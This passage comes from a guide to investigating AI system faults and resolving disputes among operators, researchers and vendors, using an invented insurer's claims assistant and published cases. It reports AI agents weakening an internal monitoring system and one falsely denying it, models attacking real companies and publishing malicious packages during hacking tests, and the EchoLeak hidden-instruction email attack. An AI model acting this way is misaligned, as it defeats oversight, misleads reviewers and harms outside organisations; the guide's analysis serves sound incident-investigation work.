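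These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the vendor's testing software always selects the most likely next word, the 20 reruns will be nearly identical and provide little more information than one. A bigger problem is that claims differ in how often they trigger the fault. Suppose 5% of claims can trigger a recommendation, each in 5% of runs, and the rest never do. The overall rate is again 0.25%. If the vendor summarises 1,200 different claims once each, it has a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If it picks one claim at random and reruns it 1,200 times, the chance is only about 5%, because that claim probably never triggers the fault. But if it starts from a claim that has already produced a recommendation, 59 runs are enough for a 95% chance.

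The search for a cause should begin with reruns of the claims that went wrong, because the fault is likely to be most common there and each test takes the least effort. Reruns only show how often a particular claim produces the fault, so estimating the harm requires fresh claims, which show how often the fault occurs in daily work.

It takes more runs to show that a change removed the fault than to reproduce the fault. If the researcher summarises 1,200 fresh claims with the old instruction and 1,200 with a new one, the old instruction might produce three recommendations and the new one none. If the instruction made no difference, all three would still come from the old instruction one time in eight. With 2,400 claims for each instruction, six recommendations to none would be a more typical result, and all six would come from the old instruction by chance only one time in 64.

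### A test on which the explanations differ

The insurer's researcher suspects both the instruction to flag anything unusual and the old claim files. Removing both at once might stop the recommendations but wouldn't show which mattered. The researcher instead runs each of the ten affected claims 100 times in each of four set-ups, or 4,000 runs in total, a tenth of what the assistant handles in a normal week.

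If the instruction alone is responsible, the recommendations should persist without the old files. If the files alone are responsible, they should persist without the instruction. If the fault needs both, they should nearly vanish when either is missing. Here is an invented result:

| | Instruction in place | Instruction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old files in place | 50 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Old files removed | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

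This is strong evidence that, in the current version of the assistant, the recommendations on these claims depend on the two together. It also makes the vendor's clean reruns easier to understand. At a rate of 5%, even if the vendor had picked one of the ten affected claims, there was a 36% chance that all 20 runs would be clean.

Even a thousand runs cover only ten claims, so the researcher should repeat the test on some of the several hundred that the keyword search may find. The test also doesn't explain why the recommendations began on a Tuesday if the instruction and the files had both been there for a year. Only the vendor can investigate that, by running the same claims on the version from before Monday's update. If the old version produces almost no recommendations, the update made the existing combination of instruction and files harmful. If it produces as many as the new one, the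 update wasn't the cause, and the lead has to look again at what else changed.

The finding should give a separate level of confidence for each part of the explanation, because a single phrase such as "high confidence" would hide differences between them. A simple scale is enough. A cause is established if the fault appears when it is present and disappears when it is removed, with everything else unchanged. It is probable if the evidence favours it but another serious explanation remains possible. The insurer could record the combination of instruction and files as established for the ten claims, and the role of the update as probable until the vendor reports its test.

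### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic faced most of these difficulties in the summer of 2025. In early August, users began to complain that Claude, its language model, was giving worse answers. The complaints looked like ordinary criticism, and Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company's engineers found three separate serving faults that overlapped in time.

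| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Known reach | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine; no percentage given | 2 September |
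| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | The software sometimes dropped the likeliest next word from consideration | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; suspected for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error shows that a fault can begin well before complaints rise. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers. That change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but the error was already more than three weeks old. An investigator who assumed that the fault began when complaints rose would have blamed only the routine change.

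Customers also had very different experiences, so their honest reports could contradict one another. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to have later ones misrouted too, while a colleague noticed nothing. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer the size of the insurer, with 40,000 requests a week, would have had about 320 misrouted at the initial 0.8%, 72 at Amazon's peak, and fewer than one a month on Google's service.

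The compiler fault was the hardest to trace. A compiler translates code into instructions for a particular chip. On the Google-designed chips Anthropic was using, the compiler ran some calculations at higher numerical precision than others, so two steps could rank different words as most likely, and the most likely word was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had noticed a version of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests a chip handles together). Even switching on debugging tools could change the behaviour, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

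The workaround suppressed the symptoms for about eight months while the engineers still didn't understand the fault. The insurer could make the same mistake if it deleted one line of the instructions, saw the recommendations stop and recorded that line as the whole cause.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which looked like random variation. Staff knew that complaints were rising but had no good way to match them to recent changes. The company has since promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use.

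If 0.8% of requests go wrong and each loses a fifth of its chance of success, a test suite's average score falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. That is well within the noise of many tests, which makes it less surprising that the evaluations did not detect the problem. This account comes from Anthropic, which denies deliberately degrading its models to save money and had an interest in showing that it had not. The account is still more useful than a bare denial because it includes dates, rates and code that others can compare with their own experience.

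### Other inquiries by vendors

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, soon after a new model launched in September 2025. A small team spent a working week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long sessions lost accuracy each time the software replaced the conversation with a summary to save space. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

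The team also published its negative results, which many companies leave out. It compared months of raw data sent to the model and found two extra line breaks, which it judged harmless. It also tested recent prompt changes and web search, and ruled out both as causes. Readers can see which explanations the team considered and judge whether it missed any.

The inquiry may have missed at least one fault. In January 2026, John Zachary Fitch reported a further Codex fault that he dates to a release of 1 October 2025, so it would have been present throughout the inquiry. By his account, programs that Codex launched could receive different settings from those on the user's machine, and Codex then fell back without a clear error message. The problem appeared only in released versions and only on some set-ups. Tibo and colleagues had tested a range of releases that included the affected one, but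 their test machines may not have had a set-up that triggered it. Fitch's is a single, unchecked account, but it fits the general point that a search which finds no large cause rules out only the causes it could have detected.

In March and April 2026 Anthropic investigated more complaints about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that this time the faults were in the product and the model servers were working properly. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of just once. An instruction to keep answers short had also made the code worse.

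Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to test their effect, and ran a broader set of evaluations than they had used before launch. One evaluation showed a 3% drop. A single drop among many evaluations may be due to chance, but this one appeared in two different models, and withdrawing the instruction had little downside. The deletion bug took more than a week to confirm because two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the same version as the public, much as OpenAI had done during the Codex inquiry. A vendor that tells the insurer a test found no problem should therefore say whether it used the insurer's exact version and settings or its own.

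OpenAI's best-documented case of a learned tendency began after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Its models started mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how staff tested whether the models were copying an internet trend. If they were, the word should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT's responses, but an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

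The Nerdy personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit, but goblins also appeared when nobody had selected that personality. The researchers compared outputs from training and found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. As the habit grew in training with the Nerdy instructions, it grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concluded that a habit rewarded in one setting had spread to others, and that training later models on earlier models' answers may have reinforced it.

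The evidence for this is good but indirect, because OpenAI doesn't report training an otherwise identical model without the reward to see whether the references to goblins disappeared. No customer could have obtained this evidence, since only OpenAI had access to the rewards and training outputs. If the insurer's assistant still recommended refusals when given plain instructions and no old files, the insurer could reasonably suspect that the model had learned this tendency in training, but would need the model provider to confirm it.

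In all four inquiries, users or staff noticed the problem before routine evaluations detected it. This is partly because companies rarely publish reports on faults they catch before launch.

### What an investigator needs to know about an agent

An AI agent produces longer chains of events than a summarising tool, because each action changes what the agent sees next. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that aviation and other safety-critical fields use to trace human error. It sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and matches each to the records that could reveal it.

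| Kind of cause | What it includes | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | System prompt, logs from each part of the scaffolding, technical documentation, change logs |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, faulty or excessive tools, poor or malicious information | User prompts, web pages and files the agent received, the tools' versions, permissions, state and errors |
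| Cognitive errors | Failing to notice an input, misreading it, choosing a bad action or carrying out an action badly | Written reasoning, responses and actions |

To reconstruct an event, investigators need timestamps, the AI system's exact version and settings, and access to the system itself. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the version, non-sensitive settings and basic facts about the tools, and that developers keep the full logs for investigators who ask. Sensitive logs can then stay private until a case is serious enough to justify opening them.

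An incident can have all three kinds of cause at once. In the invented case, the instruction to flag anything unusual is a system factor, the old files containing "refuse" are a contextual factor, and treating a past handler's decision as advice about a new claim is an error of understanding. These form a chain that the insurer could break at more than one point. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only to describe visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. Investigators usually need to explain a cognitive error, because saying "the assistant misunderstood the file" only restates that the summary was faulty and doesn't identify anything to repair.

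Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information shows that the email was the trigger and that the filters failed, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These would need different repairs, and only the logs and written reasoning could help to tell them apart.

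The framework is a proposal, and its list of causes is explicitly incomplete. The list has no obvious place for faults in the systems that serve a model, so an investigator who relied on it alone might not have looked for any of the three that Anthropic found in 2025. The framework also depends on logs that may have been deleted or never stored. At the time, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

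### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

Asking the assistant why it recommended refusal may not reveal the cause, because a model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text. If somebody asks in a new session, the model may have only the summary to work from, and its explanation will be much like that of a person reading the summary for the first time.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards. Ezell and colleagues cite tests in which an OpenAI model wrote out its plan to cheat before cheating. But they also cite research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the intention. Logs of what the agent did are more reliable, provided the agent couldn't alter them.

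The model's explanation can still suggest a test. Suppose the explanation is that the assistant recommended refusal because the claim exceeded the policy limit. The researcher can copy the claim, raise the limit above the amount claimed, and rerun both versions several hundred times. If the assistant recommends refusal equally often for both, the limit was not the reason.

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system while doing routine coding work, and that one of them later incorrectly denied having done so (*OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, The Straits Times). A reviewer who relied on that agent's account would have wrongly concluded that it had not weakened the system.

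### When the cause is not established

OpenAI said of the same events that it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour". According to the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, it was still considering whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had some tendency to avoid oversight. OpenAI reported that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and had then read ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. That fits either explanation, because an agent that read its instructions too literally could reason in the same words as one looking for an excuse.

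To test whether an agent is over-literal or tends to avoid oversight, researchers could give it equally ambiguous instructions, some of which seem to permit weakening a safeguard and some of which seem to permit dropping an unimportant feature. An over-literal agent should do both about equally often, while an agent that tends to avoid oversight should weaken the safeguard more often. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify it. Until OpenAI has results, it is more accurate to leave the cause open than to choose the more comfortable explanation.

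"Cause not established" is the right finding when the remaining explanations predict the same results on every feasible test, or when the test that would decide between them needs a record or version that no longer exists. It is also right when the tests were too small to distinguish the explanations and nobody can enlarge them in time. It is the wrong finding if a feasible test remains but the parties would rather not pay for it.

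One can reasonably object to allowing this finding at all. It suits a vendor that would otherwise be blamed and a manager who wants the assistant back in use, and reviewers may choose it because it offends nobody. The insurer can make it less convenient by requiring the review lead to list the explanations ruled out, those still possible, the test that would distinguish between them, and why nobody ran it.

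An organisation can fix a fault without knowing its cause. Anthropic couldn't reproduce its compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution. If the insurer's vendor has deleted the version from before the Monday update, nobody can establish why the recommendations began that week. The insurer can still remove both the instruction and the old files, then search the next week's 40,000 summaries. If the search finds no recommendations, the rule of three puts the remaining rate at no more than about three a week, counting only wording the search can recognise. A single new recommendation would be reason to reopen the case.

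## Settling disagreements between operators, researchers and vendors

People can accept a test result and still disagree about what to do. The insurer in the invented case now knows that, on the ten affected claims, the recommendations depended on the combination of an instruction and some old claim files. The operations manager wants to remove the instruction but keep the files, because claims handlers find them useful. The researcher wants to remove both. The vendor denies that its Monday update contributed, and its lawyer has asked who will pay for the clerks' reading time.

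One person shouldn't settle all of these disputes. The chief risk officer can't decide by rank whether the update changed the assistant's behaviour, because that takes testing, and more testing won't show who owes money under the contract.

### Five kinds of dispute

| Dispute | In the invented case | Method | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | How many summaries recommended refusal, and did any claimant lose money? | Search the records and count | Review lead |
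| Why it happened | Did the update contribute? | A test on which the explanations predict different results | Review lead, after hearing the researcher and the vendor |
| How serious it is | Is a wrongful refusal that the insurer later corrects a minor matter? | Severity scale, plus the views of people affected | Review lead for the rating; chief risk officer for the risk the insurer will accept |
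| What remedy | Should the old files stay? | Comparison of costs, benefits and remaining risk | Chief risk officer |
| Who pays | Does the vendor owe the insurer for the extra checking? | The contract and the law | Both companies by negotiation, then an outside decider |

Disputes about what happened should come first, because they are usually the easiest to settle and the other disputes depend on them. If the manager believes there were ten recommendations and the researcher believes there were several hundred, they will also disagree about severity. A search of the stored summaries may resolve both disagreements in an afternoon.

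A test, rather than seniority, should settle a dispute about why something happened. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model called Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The test set-up was an obvious possible cause, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Anthropic later replayed the exercise from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models under similar conditions, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The set-up made the attack possible, but most of the difference in these rates must come from the model.

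People can agree on every fact and still disagree about how serious the harm is. Technical experts have no special authority on that question or on the choice of remedy. The researcher can say how often the assistant will recommend refusal, but someone who answers for the consequences should decide how many wrongful refusals the insurer will tolerate.

Establishing what caused a fault doesn't settle who pays for it. The contract may cap a vendor's liability so that it owes almost nothing for a fault it caused, or require it to cover a loss it didn't cause. CoSAI proposes that as AI agents become more autonomous, responsibility should shift from their users to the companies that build the application and the agent platform. This is an industry proposal, so a court would still start from the contract.

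### What workers and developers want from the AI

Some disputes over how serious a problem is and how to fix it begin long before anything goes wrong, because the people who build a system and those who use it want different things from it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how often this difference leads to incidents.

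The researchers asked 202 workers and 197 US-based developers what an AI system should be like for particular tasks. Respondents rated their preferences on a five-point scale between 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as fast or explainable, and imaginative or practical. The researchers also used GPT-5, a language model, to find the workplace incidents among 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database. They could match 214 of these workplace incidents to tasks in the survey. They then used GPT-5 to assess from news reports whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened if it had not. Two researchers checked samples of these assessments and largely agreed with them.

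By this method, a mismatch between the system and workers' wishes contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (84%). The most common mismatch was that systems gave basic answers when workers wanted precise ones. In personnel work, systems tended to give fast, definitive answers when workers wanted explanations. The paper attributes 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' choices, but its own counts (293 of 378) give 78%.

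The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost any wrong answer can count as insufficiently precise, so the method would find a mismatch in many ordinary errors. The paper does not compare these systems with ones that caused no incident, which might have been just as far from what workers wanted. As far as the paper shows, the surveyed developers had not built the systems in the incidents, so their general preferences are a poor guide to what the developers of those systems intended. Only 153 of the workers and 193 of the developers had rated tasks that appeared in the matched incidents. The incidents came mostly from news reports, many of them American.

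The study is more useful as a source of questions. One of its cases is Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers, which dismissed drivers with little human review. An engineer said that people inside the company thought the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". The dismissed drivers are unlikely to have agreed, and further analysis of the software could not have resolved that disagreement. At the insurer, the review lead should therefore ask clerks and claims handlers what they need from a summary before anyone chooses a remedy. If handlers want precise facts and the vendor has been improving speed, they will keep disagreeing about what counts as a fault.

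### Keeping liability apart from the fact-finding

The review lead should establish the facts in a separate document from the one the two companies' lawyers use to argue about money. If the two are combined, every technical statement could be read as an admission of liability. A vendor's engineer who would otherwise write "the update probably made this worse" will write "we found no defect", and both statements may be defensible.

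The objection is that the parties won't speak freely while someone can still sue them, because a lawyer can read both documents even if they are separate. This fear is reasonable, since any lawyer would tell a client who might be sued to say as little as possible. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that a mainstream cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and regulatory action for similar mistakes, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson.

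The insurer and its vendor can reduce the problem by signing a short agreement before their engineers start talking. Under it, neither company could treat statements or tests made for the review as admissions by the other. Existing records, such as logs and emails, would remain usable, because otherwise a company could make a damaging log unusable just by handing it over. The companies could also agree a provisional split of the review's costs, so that each statement has less effect on who pays. A lawyer needs to draft the agreement because the protection varies between countries. It would not, and should not, bind regulators or claimants.

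Evidence from medicine suggests that organisations can admit errors without facing more lawsuits. Between 2001 and 2003 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in Annals of Internal Medicine in 2010 that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study compared one institution before and after the change, and claims were also falling elsewhere in the state, so the programme may not explain the whole decline.

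### A procedure for resolving disputes

When a disagreement is holding up a decision, the parties can take these steps:

1. Write down the exact point in dispute, in words that everyone accepts.
2. Agree a test, and record what each possible result would mean before running it.
3. Set a deadline, and a rule for how the system operates until then.
4. Let one named person decide and give reasons.
5. Attach recorded dissent, a written statement of disagreement that stays with the finding and goes to whoever closes the case.
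6. Allow an appeal one level up, at most twice.

The first step, writing a question that can be tested, often takes the longest. The parties might replace "Is the assistant safe?", which nobody can test, with "With the instruction removed and the old files in place, does the assistant still recommend refusal on new claims?" While drafting the question, they may discover that they disagree about less than they thought, or that their dispute is of a different kind.

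Writing down what each result would mean before running a test prevents people from explaining away a result they dislike. It also exposes useless tests. If the vendor had done this, somebody would probably have noticed that 20 clean reruns would show almost nothing.

The interim rule matters because the side it favours has little reason to hurry. That is the manager if the assistant runs without restriction during the dispute, and the researcher if it is off. The simplest rule is to leave any existing pause or restriction in place. If the deadline passes without a test, the named person decides on the evidence available.

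A dissent should fit on a page and state what the writer disputes, what evidence would change their mind and what they expect to go wrong. A prediction such as "recommendations will reappear within a month" lets the insurer check later whether the dissenter was right. Requiring a prediction also discourages people from objecting to everything to avoid blame.

The limit of two appeals is harder to justify, because a third might occasionally reach the right decision. The reason for the limit is that each level up knows less about the system, and without it people with time to spare would win by exhausting everyone else. At the insurer, a dispute about facts can go from the review lead to the chief risk officer, who may order another test but may not rewrite the finding, and then to the board's risk committee. A dispute about the remedy starts with the chief risk officer and can go to the chief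 executive and then to the same committee. The limit should never stop anyone from reporting a danger or a suspected crime to the authorities.

A weak test agreed in advance can bind people to a bad conclusion, particularly if only one side understands the statistics. The review lead should therefore have someone from neither side check the test's design. If no test is feasible, the procedure can only produce a clear, timely decision with its uncertainty stated. This procedure is excessive for minor errors, such as a misdated summary.

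### Outside routes

The insurer's procedure can't bind the vendor. The insurer can decide how to use the assistant without the vendor's agreement, but disagreements about the vendor's records, model or money may need someone from outside to settle them.

| Route | What it suits | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly appointed expert | A dispute about the cause | An opinion, binding only if the parties agree | The losing side can ignore it |
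| Expert determination | One narrow technical or financial question | Binding under the contract | Very little right of appeal |
| Arbitration | A wider contract dispute, especially between countries | A binding award, which courts in most countries will enforce | Expensive, usually private, and limited to those who agreed to it |
| Court | A dispute about law, or one that involves people who signed no contract | A binding judgment, usually public | Often slow and expensive |

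The mildest option is for the companies to appoint an expert jointly, share the fee and give the expert the same records. The expert answers to both companies, unlike an investigator who is independent of all the parties.

In expert determination, the parties agree to accept the expert's answer. English courts will generally uphold it even if it is wrong, as long as the expert answered the question put to them and there was no fraud. Many contracts add an exception for obvious errors. The wording of the question is therefore very important. An expert can answer "Did the Monday update at least double the rate of recommendations on these 200 claims?" in a week or two, whereas "Was the vendor at fault?" mixes engineering with law.

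Arbitration resembles a private trial in which the arbitrators hear evidence and decide both the facts and the law. Its main advantage is that awards can be enforced abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts recognise awards made in other member countries. A court is better when one side needs an order forcing the other to disclose records, or when the public has an interest in the answer.

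The insurer and vendor have to agree on the first three routes, preferably in the original contract. None of them stops a wrongly refused claimant from complaining to an ombudsman or suing.

### The dispute over Epic's sepsis model

The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because there were too many, but this did not settle how accurate the model behind them was. The model's vendor, Epic, had told customers that its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

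In June 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university published their own validation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. The model's AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Tuning can help, but the researchers had used a threshold within the range Epic recommended, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

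Part of the gap arose because the two sides measured performance differently. When Wong and colleagues judged predictions by whether sepsis followed within the next 4 to 24 hours, instead of over the whole hospital stay, the AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.76, close to the bottom of Epic's range. The parties could have narrowed their dispute by agreeing beforehand on a definition of sepsis and a scoring period, but this would not have fixed the model, which missed two-thirds of cases at its working threshold.

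Each hospital had the authority to change the threshold or switch off the alerts, but only Epic could change the model. No one could make Epic and the hospitals accept a common test. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. The overhaul came about 16 months after the Michigan study and three years after the last hospital stay in its data. The changes match several of the researchers' criticisms, which suggests the outside evidence mattered, though Epic may have had other reasons.

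Later research made the original model look less accurate. Fahad Kamran and colleagues reported in NEJM AI in 2024 that its AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before any sign that doctors had begun treatment. The model's predictions seem to have relied partly on signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

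A mediocre predictor can still be useful. In a randomised comparison published in 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues sent the model's warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some of 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. So a hospital with staff to act on the alerts could be right to keep them even if the vendor was wrong about the model's accuracy. Neither study tested the revised model, and a hospital that uses it needs to validate it on its own patients.

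### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with Horizon, conventional accounting software that didn't use AI. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the Post Office's British branches. From its introduction in 1999 and 2000, Horizon showed shortfalls that many subpostmasters couldn't explain. When these subpostmasters, the operators in this dispute, reported that the software might be wrong, the Post Office and Fujitsu mostly told them it was sound.

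The Post Office held nearly all the authority. It investigated shortfalls, demanded repayment under the subpostmasters' contracts and, in England and Wales, prosecuted people itself. It therefore decided what had happened in disputes over money it was claiming. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. That evidence was at Fujitsu, which kept records of known errors that subpostmasters couldn't see. One of Fujitsu's engineers also gave evidence for the prosecution about the company's own product.

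Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that courts had convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon data, and that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, but the Post Office maintained that the data was always accurate.

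In December 2019, almost 20 years after the Post Office introduced Horizon nationally, 555 subpostmasters won a High Court ruling that errors in the software could and did create false shortfalls. The judge relied heavily on Fujitsu's log of known errors and its internal fault reports. A former Fujitsu engineer also testified that its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. Many convictions stood until Parliament overturned them in 2024.

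The Horizon case shows a risk in the advice to keep liability out of fact-finding. Fujitsu's records came out because the subpostmasters sued. An agreement to protect candid statements helps parties who already have access to the evidence. Without a right to the records, such an agreement could have protected Fujitsu and the Post Office from the people they harmed. Many subpostmasters were also told that nobody else had reported the problem. An operator who is told this should ask the vendor in writing how many other customers have reported something similar and how it searched for those reports.

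### The tests run with Irregular

Irregular is a company that tests AI models for security risks before release. During its hacking exercises in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies. The dispute that followed was mostly about whether to blame the test environment, the models or the arrangements between the companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases. In one, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, which it blamed on a "misunderstanding"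 with Irregular. It judged the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour fits what people intend.

OpenAI and Meta also pointed to the test environment. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI describing a misconfiguration that connected the test to the public internet. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure test nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

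Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's model, Gemini, broke into three companies in May during a security test. It guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said that Gemini had mistaken the companies for part of the test and had stopped in each case. According to ETV Bharat, Google also said that it did not need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended. The companies might not accept that the checks had worked if they took effect only after the break-ins.

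Irregular answered on 14 August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, attributing the shared company name to "human oversight" and saying that internet access was available unintentionally. It said all the public disclosures up to then concerned one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario and showed nothing notable about any particular model. When Google confirmed its case in September, Irregular said the same issue had caused it.

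The claim of a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario in each of the three cases. The companies could settle this factual dispute from the test logs. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins one incident. He also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching names: its staff had made a mistake, the real website was too obscure to find, or such a website could appear after the test was designed. Each explanation would require a different remedy.

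Above all, the laboratories and Irregular needed to agree in writing on whether the tests should have internet access. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that they had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically did have it. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes necessary for realism. A signed specification for each test would show who departed from which terms, but neither Anthropic's post nor Irregular's includes one. In July, Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies, but by 31 August it was describing a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. Both descriptions can be true, but the second puts more of the blame on Irregular.

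The models reached real companies because they had open internet access, but that doesn't explain why some carried on after seeing signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs, but that did not make it stop. A newer research model did stop. Anthropic warned that these were isolated cases, not a controlled comparison. A fairer test would be to replay each model from the same point, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in the separate British case.

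Anthropic changed its view because of the test transcripts. It began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and identified the three cases by the next day. But its search had missed a batch of transcripts, and in August, while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, it found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. By then Anthropic was most concerned about the reckless behaviour of Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic had first explained the cases as an operational failure, and that explanation was incomplete.

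Each laboratory had authority over its own model and announcement, and Irregular had authority over the test environment, but nobody had authority to make a finding for all of them. Irregular told the laboratories concerned in late July, but they disclosed their cases separately over seven weeks (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Irregular did not give the total number of incidents in its post, and its audit was still under way. A customer of a testing company should therefore ask for a contract that requires both sides to sign a specification before each test and the company to give prompt notice when another customer's test goes wrong in the same environment.

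### The insurer's agreed test

The invented insurer still has to decide whether the old files can stay. In the earlier test on the ten affected claims, removing the instruction cut the recommendations from 50 in 1,000 runs to 2 in 1,000. The manager thinks this is good enough. The researcher replies that the rate is not zero, and that ten claims can't represent 40,000 claims a week.

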